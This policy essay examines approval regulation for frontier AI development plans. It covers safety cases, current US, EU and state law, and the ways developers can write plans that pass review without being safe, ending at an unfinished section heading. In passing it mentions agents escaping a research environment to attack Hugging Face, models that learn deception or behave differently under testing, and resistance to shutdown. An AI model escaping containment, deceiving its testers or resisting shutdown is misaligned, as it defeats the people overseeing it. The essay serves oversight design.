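# Approving AI development plans when developers can write them to pass review

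## What an AI development plan is and who would approve it

A company that trains one of the most capable AI models mostly decides for itself when to begin, what precautions to take and whether the model is fit to release. Some legislators and researchers want a public authority to share in those decisions. The most demanding version of this idea is approval regulation, under which a firm may not proceed until a regulator has accepted its evidence, as already happens with new medicines and nuclear power stations. For AI, much of the evidence would come in a written development plan, in which the developer describes what it will train, the risks it expects, its safeguards and the conditions under which it will stop.

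The central part of such a plan is an argument that the whole undertaking is safe enough. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries call this a safety case, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. A safety case argues in explicit steps, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It has four components. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's illustrative sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The arguments break the objectives down into smaller claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence, such as test results or reports from outside testers, supports the claims.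 The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access to the model and how much further training the developer may add before it must write a new case.

Unlike a file of test results or a checklist of good practice, a safety case must conclude that the risk is acceptable, and its reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following design rules did not make firms examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, and safety cases spread through industries that had relied on such rules. Other critics think that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do.

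Their main example is deployment, when a developer puts a finished model into use, but they add that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. OpenAI has since issued guidelines for training safety cases. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer can instead offer forecasts, results from earlier or smaller models, and a description of its safeguards. The reviewer then has to judge how well these apply to the planned model.

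### Compliant plans and safe plans

A plan is compliant when it meets the written requirements of the review, whether or not the risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator requires models to score below a set limit on a test of how well they can break into computer systems. A developer tests its model without the software tools that a real attacker would add, and reports a score below the limit. The plan is compliant, but the model with those tools may be far more dangerous than the regulator meant to allow.

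A plan can also break the rules without making anyone less safe. Suppose the rules require a filter to screen users' requests, and a developer wants to train a small experimental model, let a single team measure it for a month and then delete it. The developer has left the filter out of the plan because the model will have no users.

A regulator that looks only for compliance will accept the weak cyber test and turn down the short experiment. Accepting a plan that is not safe enough is a false approval, and turning down one that is safe enough is a false refusal. False refusals are easier to discover because the developer knows its own case and will complain. A false approval may stay hidden until something goes wrong, and perhaps even then if luck or another safeguard prevents the harm. A regulator that learns mainly from complaints will therefore hear far more about its false refusals than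 its false approvals.

### Why the developer writes the plan

For practical reasons, the developer writes the document on which its own permission depends. It holds the earlier models, whose behaviour is the best available guide to the next one, as well as the training data and the records of past runs, and it employs most of the people who understand them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, similarly explains that companies are left to design their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer that writes its own safety case can choose the methods that suit a particular system, while a regulator's list of approved methods would soon be out of date.

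A regulator could hire experts and write the plan itself, but it would still depend on the developer for nearly every fact in it. An assessor (an outside person or body that examines a developer's models, records or staff and reports on them) would depend on the developer less, but would still depend on it even when embedded there. So the realistic choice is between ways of checking a plan that the developer has written.

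The developer writing the plan has a stake in whether it is approved. It knows which tests it ran and did not report, and which wording a reviewer is likely to accept. The developer can also be wrong despite its expertise. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). A plan can thus mislead a regulator because the developer shaded the truth or because it believed something false.

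### An invented application

The following application is invented, and no company has filed it. A developer asks a regulator for permission to start a reinforcement-learning run above 10^27 operations. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model so that the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Operations are the single arithmetic steps that the computers carry out, and legislators use their number as a rough sign of how capable a model may become. In its plan the applicant makes four claims:

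- The model will stay below a stated level of cyber capability, i.e. skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.
- Training will not reward deception.
- The model cannot reach systems outside the developer's own training environment.
- Staff or monitoring software would notice any harmful attempt in time to stop the run.

These claims call for different kinds of evidence. The claim about cyber capability is a forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet. The claim about outside systems concerns existing computers and network connections, so an inspector could examine them before the run begins. The applicant can show the training tasks and scoring procedure in advance, but whether training rewards deception also depends on whether the model learns deceptive behaviors that the scoring misses, which the applicant can't show beforehand. The claim about monitoring depends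 on speed as well as accuracy, because it fails if a correct alarm comes too late.

The claims also depend on one another. If the model is much better at hacking than the applicant forecast, the barriers around it may fail to contain it. If it has learned to deceive, it may also pass the tests that the applicant relies on for all its other claims.

### What governments can refuse in December 2026

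In early December 2026, this developer would not have to apply to anyone before starting a training run. California and the European Union do not require an official to accept a plan first, nor does any US federal statute.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations, a tenth of the size of the invented run. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes what the law requires and how California can enforce it. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a "frontier AI framework", a company-wide policy on how it assesses catastrophic risks, involves third parties and protects its models from theft. It must also send the state summaries, quarterly by default, of its assessments of the risk from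 using its models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must report an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company doesn't need the state's permission for a run or a release.

Buhl and colleagues point out that a framework applies to all of a company's frontier systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system and must also justify the framework by explaining why following it keeps the risk acceptable. SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover and makes the company's promises enforceable, but a company can reduce the number of commitments it might break by promising less on those topics.

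New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to the Californian law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and sets a deadline of 72 hours, instead of 15 days, for incident reports. Illinois has a similar law. All three laws give the state documents to read and, initially, something to enforce after the fact. Singer and colleagues value the evidence this generates, because policymakers who do not yet know which rules would work can observe what companies do, have government bodies verify it and legislate later on better information. That is a reasonable defence of disclosure as a first step, but disclosure offers little help if a single run goes badly wrong before policymakers have learned enough to legislate.

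The EU regulates the testing of models more closely. The AI Act's safety requirements apply to developers that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, describes how to comply. Signatories assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also bring in independent external evaluators for a new model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Enforcement began in August 2026. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

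This amounts to scrutiny of a model around the time of release, with a power to act against it on the market, rather than advance approval of a plan. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the regime depends more on when a model enters the market than on when training begins. The hypothetical applicant could begin its training run months before meeting the European evaluators.

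The main federal instrument in the United States is an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the order to 1 June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its blueprint for federal rules. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the order created a voluntary process through which developers share models with the government before public release. Officials therefore review a model shortly before release, and they have nothing to reject if the developer doesn't take part.

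The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 followed the order. A suspension comes too late to change how the developer trained the model or what might have happened during training. Opponents of heavy regulation have also criticized the handling of the order's wider policy. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* cites the White House's application of its evaluation framework as a warning that officials with wide discretion will use that discretion arbitrarily and unfairly. The objection also applies with some force to approval regulation, because a regulator who can refuse a plan for vague reasons could do so arbitrarily or unfairly.

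In September, President Trump and the heads of several large AI and chip companies added an accord. AP describes it as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits.

### What the proposals would add

The bill that comes closest to approval regulation is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set clear rules and "model review processes". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that, after the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and the models would need approval before deployment. The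 Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions only the approval before deployment.

If the bill works as Tom's Guide describes it, the state could stop the invented run before it began and could later stop the release of the model. It is less clear whether the state would authorise each run or only the laboratory. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permitting process that gives laboratories credentials to work on "advanced" AI, a category that the head of the new department would define and could adjust over time. A laboratory might earn these credentials once, for its general competence, and then start a run whose specific risks no official had considered. Wilkins also reports that laboratories would have to open their digital and physical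 infrastructure, including data centres, to the department's head, so officials could inspect individual runs if they chose to.

The sponsors also don't list in their summary what an applicant must file. They leave the review processes to the new agency, whose choices would largely determine whether review catches unsafe plans or only incomplete ones.

The bill's ban on superintelligence complicates the review. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more concrete criteria from the bill, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human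 tries to shut the system down. If the invented applicant's forecast of cyber capability is wrong, officials could therefore have to prohibit the model instead of being allowed to approve it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) relies on disclosure and outside verification. Its 22 July text, under the name of Republican Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other matters, their risk thresholds and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A third party would audit their compliance every year. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, these verifiers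 would have access to unredacted materials and records at any time and would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

"Acceptable" has an unusual meaning in the bill, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Buhl and colleagues' sketch limits the risk alone, so a model with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths would fail however useful it was. Under the bill, a verifier could find the same risk acceptable if the expected benefits were large enough. Developers have strong reasons to expect large benefits from their own models, so it is easier for them to argue that they meet the bill's standard.

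Under the FRONTIER Act, no official would approve a developer's plan in advance, but a verifier's plan would need advance approval. An organisation seeking a verifier's licence would have to submit its proposed methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who could grant the licence only after finding every element of them adequate. The Secretary of Commerce would have an emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a developer's model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

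The hypothetical run could therefore start without permission, and the government could use an emergency power to halt it midway. An official who was not convinced of an imminent danger would let the run continue, whereas under approval regulation, an official who was not convinced by the plan would keep the run from starting.

According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic's discussion draft also sets a threshold for government action. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, the same figures as in the FRONTIER Act. The Cato Institute welcomes this kind of threshold because a clear line leaves officials less room for arbitrary shutdowns. But a threshold for intervening against dangerous models is of limited use in deciding whether a developer may begin a training run, because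 the dispute at that stage is about how probable such harm is.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could examine plans, models or documents, and it might find technical staff more easily than a government agency could. Developers would have to comply with its refusals only if a statute or contract required them to, so the body alone would not amount to approval regulation.

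The November 2026 elections made a federal law more likely but did not settle which one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the Sanders-Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act.

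Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is reworking it and may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The new version would displace only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would require developers to get a permit.

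Other members of Congress are preparing measures that fall elsewhere on the same scale. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner plans a process, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test and verify models, and Representative Ted Lieu plans to require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly intends to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a bill and had not agreed whether federal rules should override state rules.

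## How a plan can pass review without being safe

A regulator has to judge a plan by things it can see, such as test scores, descriptions of safeguards and the quality of the argument. These signs may track safety fairly closely when nothing depends on them, because a careful developer usually has better ones than a careless developer. Once approval depends on them, the developer has a reason to improve the signs themselves, and the easiest way to do that may leave the risk unchanged. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control.

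The developer in the invented application has at least five ways to pass review without making its plan safe. It can report only favourable evidence, choose tests that the model is likely to pass, define the plan's scope to exclude the main hazard, word its commitments so that they require little, or redraft until the plan meets the reviewer's known concerns on paper. Only some of this is dishonest, meaning that the developer states what it believes to be false or hides what the regulator has asked for. A law against false statements will not catch a developer that misleads the regulator with true statements or that has misled itself.

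### Reporting only favourable evidence

The applicant's forecast of cyber capability is based largely on tests of its previous model. Suppose the applicant ran 20 of these tests, with different tools and time limits, and included only the five lowest scores in the plan. Those five scores are accurate, but a reviewer cannot tell from the plan that the other 15 exist.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the US system for approving new drugs could work for frontier AI. One failure it describes is a regulator that observes the laboratory but not all of its tests. A drug company can't easily run a trial in secret, because it must first register the drug with the regulator and because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part. Even so, many pivotal drug trials go unreported. An AI developer can often test a model on its own computers without outsiders. It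 can therefore withhold results more easily than a drug company, unless it has to register its tests in advance, as medical researchers do with trials.

Leaving out results is plainly dishonest if the regulator has asked for every result and the developer certifies that the list is complete, but not if the regulator has asked for "evidence in support of the claim". Developers can also leave out alarming results without meaning to hide anything. An engineer who gets an alarming score may look for a fault in the test and find one, while an engineer who gets a reassuring score moves on to other work. The discarded results will then be mostly the alarming ones.

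A little statistics shows how far a selected score can mislead. Let V be the true safety of a plan, E the error of the test and S = V + E the score that the regulator sees. Count all three from the average plan, in units of the standard deviation of V, which is the typical distance between a plan and the average. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves, the expected safety of a plan with score S is

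S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)),

where the variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a score of 2 implies an expected safety of 1. Noise with twice the standard deviation of V has four times the variance. The fraction then falls to one fifth, and the same score of 2 implies an expected safety of only 0.4.

The formula applies even if the developer is honest. If it draws up ten plans, scores them all on the same test and submits the best one, part of the winner's lead will probably be luck. A regulator that knows how noisy the test is can discount the score accordingly. If the developer instead ran many tests on a single plan and reported the best score, the regulator also needs to know how many tests there were. Suppose there were 20, each with an independent error as large as the spread between plans. The largest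 upward error among the 20 averages about 1.87, so a reported score of 2 implies an expected safety of roughly 0.1, whereas the same score from a single test would imply 1.

### Choosing tests the model is likely to pass

A developer that reports every result still decides which tests to run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model released that February, shows how much this choice can matter. On competition-style hacking challenges, the model did about as well as its predecessor. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks on whole networks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, up from 53%. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular.

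OpenAI published all of these results and treated the model as highly capable. A developer that wanted to argue that nothing had changed could have run only the competition challenges and reported the results truthfully. The invented applicant could also run only those challenges, perhaps in good faith, because they are cheap, familiar and easy to compare across models.

A test can also miss a hazard because nobody thought of it. Carpenter and Ezell point to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They expect the same weakness in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its flaws, because testers look for the failures they have imagined. A model that behaves differently when tested would add to the problem.

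*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a regulator cannot protect itself just by taking account of how the developer chose the test. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case, and a judge knows exactly what the prosecutor chose and sees the true result. Suppose the developer is the prosecutor, the regulator is the judge, and 30 of every 100 plans are safe. The regulator approves a plan if it is at least 50% confident that the plan is safe, so with no further evidence it would refuse them all.

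The developer now designs a test that every safe plan and three in seven unsafe plans pass. Of the 100 plans, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. The regulator is therefore exactly 50% confident that a passing plan is safe, and approves it. The developer wins approval 60% of the time, and half of the approved plans are unsafe. If the regulator insists on 90% confidence, the developer has to design a harder test, which only one in 21 unsafe plans passes. The developer then wins approval 33% of the time, and a tenth of the approved plans are unsafe.

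| Out of 100 plans | Safe plans approved | Unsafe plans approved | Plans refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test, 50% confidence required | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Developer's test, 90% confidence required | 30 | 3.3 | 66.7 |
| A test that always tells safe from unsafe | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The regulator gains nothing from the developer's test under either standard. A regulator that approves at even odds must consider a false approval as bad as a correct one is good, so its 30 correct approvals and 30 false ones cancel out. It would have done equally well by refusing every plan. A regulator that demands 90% confidence must consider a false approval nine times as bad as a correct one is good, so its 3.3 false approvals cancel out its 30 correct ones. The developer has made the test just informative enough to leave the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing, so the developer gets all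 of the benefit.

Raising the standard still keeps out about 27 unsafe plans in every 100. A regulator that would break even by approving plans that are 50% likely to be safe could therefore do better by requiring 90%, provided developers believe it will refuse a plan it thinks is 60% likely to be safe. Nobody lies in this calculation. The calculation gives developers more control than they would have in practice, because few of them know how often unsafe plans would pass a given test and a regulator can order its own test.

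### Drawing the scope around the hazard

Every safety case needs a scope, since nobody can show that a model is safe for every user in every setting. The applicant could limit its plan to the training run. The plan would then not cover engineers who test partly trained versions of the model on other machines, or staff who use the finished model for months before its release. The applicant might have excellent evidence that the model cannot reach outside systems from the training environment, but no such evidence for the machines from which it is most likely to escape.

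In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026) alleges that the company builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. A reviewer who examined only the safeguards on released products might have found nothing wrong with them. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. These are allegations, and a company spokesman objects in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state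 has singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

A hazard can also fall outside the scope because it arises after the review. An approved drug remains the same molecule, but Carpenter and Ezell explain that developers and their customers can alter an AI model afterward, by training it further or by building it into software that lets it use tools and act in many steps. A regulator may then know all about the original model and never see the modified one. It isn't obvious how large a change should count as a new model, and a developer that has to propose the threshold will tend to choose the one that causes it the least trouble.

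A developer can narrow its plan's scope without being dishonest, as long as it does not claim that the plan covers more than it does. It may be taking care to claim only what the evidence supports. But a narrow scope also makes an argument look stronger, because each remaining claim is easier to defend. A reviewer who grades the argument as written could well rate a narrow plan above a broader plan whose developer tried to address the harder hazards.

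### Wording commitments so that they bind little

Much of a plan consists of promises. A developer might promise to pause the run "if credible evidence of dangerous cyber capability emerges" and to resume it "once appropriate mitigations are in place". In the middle of an expensive run, the developer would then decide what counts as credible, dangerous and appropriate. A more specific promise would be to stop if any saved version of the model solves more than 12 of 40 named tasks, and not to restart without the regulator's consent. An outsider with access to the records could show that the developer had broken the second promise, but it is hard to think of a record that would prove a breach of the first.

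Developers have honest reasons to be vague about when they would stop development. Nobody can list in advance everything that would justify stopping, and a precise limit may turn out to be wrong. A company may also fear that a strict rule will force it to stop over a faulty test. So a vague promise gives the regulator little evidence of whether the developer means to keep it.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to make vague promises, as well as a reason to promise less. A large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company that has promised only "appropriate" measures can hardly make a false statement about whether it took them.

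A developer can weaken even a precise commitment by attaching a condition that nobody can measure. It might promise round-the-clock human monitoring for any model that exceeds the cyber limit and shows "sustained strategic intent". Without an agreed test for strategic intent, the developer can always conclude that no model has met the condition.

### Redrafting until the reviewer is satisfied

Suppose a reviewer returns a plan because it doesn't explain how quickly staff would react to an alarm. The applicant adds a paragraph promising a response within ten minutes. The applicant may have hired a night shift and rehearsed the response, or may only have written the paragraph, and the revised plan could be identical in both cases. Reviewers' questions often lead to real improvements, which is a good reason to allow revisions, but reviewers can't tell from the text alone when they have.

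A developer does not have to wait for the regulator's comments. It can rehearse with a stand-in, such as a former official, a consultant who has studied past decisions, or an AI model that it has instructed to apply the regulator's published guidance. With an AI model it can also produce persuasive drafts at almost no cost. If the real reviewer wrongly passes 5% of unsafe drafts and the stand-in makes the same mistakes, the developer can keep rewriting until the stand-in passes a draft, and then submit that one. With 50 drafts and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

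1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92,

or 92%. Fourteen drafts are enough to give the developer slightly better than even odds. A better reviewer helps less than one might hope. If the reviewer wrongly passes only 1% of unsafe drafts, the developer's chance with 50 drafts falls to 39%, but 250 drafts bring it back to 92%.

However, fifty versions of one plan are similar, so the reviewer's errors are unlikely to be independent. At one extreme, the reviewer passes every draft of 5% of unsafe plans and no draft of the rest, so redrafting doesn't help and the chance that an unsafe plan passes stays at 5%. A case between this and full independence is more realistic. Suppose that half of all unsafe plans contain a flaw that no wording can hide, and that the reviewer wrongly passes 10% of the drafts of the other half. The average error rate is still 5%, but with 50 drafts the developer succeeds about 50% of the time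 overall, and almost always when wording can hide the flaw.

Correlation between errors therefore protects the regulator against random rewriting, but less so against a developer that learns from each rejection, because once the developer finds a blind spot, it can use it in every later application. A second reviewer with the same training and guidance may well have the same blind spot.

The stand-in also has to resemble the real reviewer. If only half of the unsafe drafts that fool the stand-in would also fool the real reviewer, the 92% drops to about 46%. A regulator therefore has some reason to keep part of its method private, although applicants can fairly ask to know the standard they have to meet.

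A developer can do all this without writing a false sentence. The people drafting the plan may believe it is safe and think they are just explaining it better each time. The regulator sees one polished document and isn't told about the 49 that failed.

### Who applies

The number of unsafe plans that reach a regulator depends on how easily they get through. A developer that knows its plan is unsafe will still find it worth applying if

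false-approval rate × reward from approval > cost of applying.

Suppose that approval is worth $2 billion to a developer and that preparing an application costs $20 million. If the regulator approves 5% of unsafe plans, submitting one has an expected reward of $100 million, five times its cost. If it approves 1%, the expected reward is $20 million and the developer breaks even. The regulator must therefore approve fewer than 1% of unsafe plans to deter developers from submitting them.

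*An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (Tetenov, 2016) uses this reasoning to work out how strict a regulator's statistical tests should be. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) sets it out as a game in which the regulator first announces its terms. The applicant, which knows things about its product that the regulator does not, then enters only if it expects a profit. To find the 1% limit, the regulator needs only estimates of the reward and the cost. It doesn't need to know what share of potential applicants have bad products, and this is an advantage over the persuasion calculation, which assumed that 30% of plans are safe.

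Bates and colleagues assume that applicants care only about average profit, which they call the cautious choice when the regulator does not know applicants' attitudes to risk. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies applicants that dislike risk. Such a developer might give up at a rate somewhat above 1%, because it would be trading a certain $20 million for a small chance of a large prize. A company that expects to fail without the approval might accept worse odds.

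If a developer's 50 independent drafts raise an unsafe plan's chance of approval from 5% to 92%, the plan's expected reward rises to $1.84 billion. If extra drafts cost nothing, the regulator would have to wrongly pass fewer than about one unsafe draft in 5,000 to deter the developer.

There is reason to expect developers to behave better than this. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies make most of their profits from new products, so they depend on future approvals and have a strong reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. AI developers release new models often and would be in a similar position, though the incentive weakens if a company believes that its next model will decide who wins the market. Neither this incentive nor a low false-approval rate deters a developer that wrongly believes its plan is safe, because it expects to pass on merit. The regulator has to catch that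 error by examining the plan.

### German banks and their own risk models

Bank regulation shows what can happen when firms write the risk estimates that determine how strictly they are regulated. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany applied from 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more of the loan the bank had to fund with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which banks generally preferred to minimize. A supervisor had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years.

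*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new approach. These 45 moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, then, a bank reported default estimates both for loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimates and for loans whose requirement did not. The researchers compared estimates for firms that had borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default in the coming year.

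The estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement. This reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%.

To check whether the lower estimates were more accurate, the researchers compared them with actual defaults. Between 2008 and 2012, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% on the loans where their estimates mattered, but the actual rate was between 2.1 and 3.0%, depending on the year. On the comparison loans, they predicted 2.6%, and the actual rate was between 1.9 and 2.6%. Relative to the comparison loans, the banks underestimated defaults by an extra 1.6 percentage points in 2008 and 1.0 in 2012. The error was greatest among the quarter of loans they rated safest, where they predicted a default rate of about 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks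 would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, 76% more than they were required to hold.

The banks' errors followed their incentives, which an unexpected recession would not explain, although it could have made everyone's forecasts wrong. Banks understated risk most for the loans where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year. They also charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk, which suggests that they knew about it. Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible, but think the most natural one is that banks used their freedom under the rules to reduce their capital requirements.

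The paper compares the effect to Goodhart's law and is explicitly not about outright fraud. The extra error came from loans that banks made after the reform. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when those loans came under the new rules. One possible explanation is that staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, that might have raised the estimate. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have been right to approve it, but its estimates would still have been too low overall.

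The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a bank saved a little money each time it understated a risk, while an AI developer needs a single approval. But bank supervisors had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They could compare predictions with defaults on tens of thousands of loans, and banks had to validate their models every year, yet the gap persisted in every year of the study. An AI regulator would see only a few large training runs and, it would hope, no catastrophes, so it could not use outcomes to discover that developers had been understating a small chance of disaster. The German results also suggest that outside estimates may help. Banks understated risk less for the few borrowers that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because a supervisor could have compared the two figures.

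### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Researchers have no comparable data on AI developers, but a dispute in February 2026 shows how much can depend on the wording of a company's own commitments. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

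Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that the framework required special safeguards against a model at this level deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

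OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could take it to require the safeguards whenever the company used a model with High cyber capability internally. OpenAI said it had meant that the safeguards were necessary only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, so under its interpretation the safeguards were not required.

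Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organisation, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The second objection is more serious because OpenAI's defence depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which the company admits it cannot measure well. It had no robust tests of this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI interpreted the model's results in simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and it reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours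 of work. Neither observation proves that the model had the level of autonomy meant in the framework, but OpenAI had not published a threshold that anyone could check against. It also handled its two uncertainties differently. It applied the safeguards against misuse by outsiders because it could not rule out High cyber capability, but it left out the other safeguards because it considered the substitute tests of autonomy sufficient.

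OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, which gave some protection. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, and it acknowledged that such review could not prevent harm, which a full set of safeguards would have to do.

OpenAI may well have meant the narrower reading. Writers often don't notice that a sentence has two meanings until a case arises in which the difference matters. Even so, OpenAI wrote the commitment, chose the tests that decided whether it applied, and published its interpretation on the day it released the model. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing", because SB 53 requires little more of a company than to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, describe it honestly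 and keep to it. If OpenAI had needed approval for the release, an official could have asked which reading was correct and how to measure autonomy before deciding.

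## Deciding what the developer must submit

A developer can leave out unfavourable evidence most easily when the rules don't require it. The regulator therefore does much of its work before any plan arrives, when it decides what kind of rule to write and what every filing must contain.

### Safeguards, outcomes or plans

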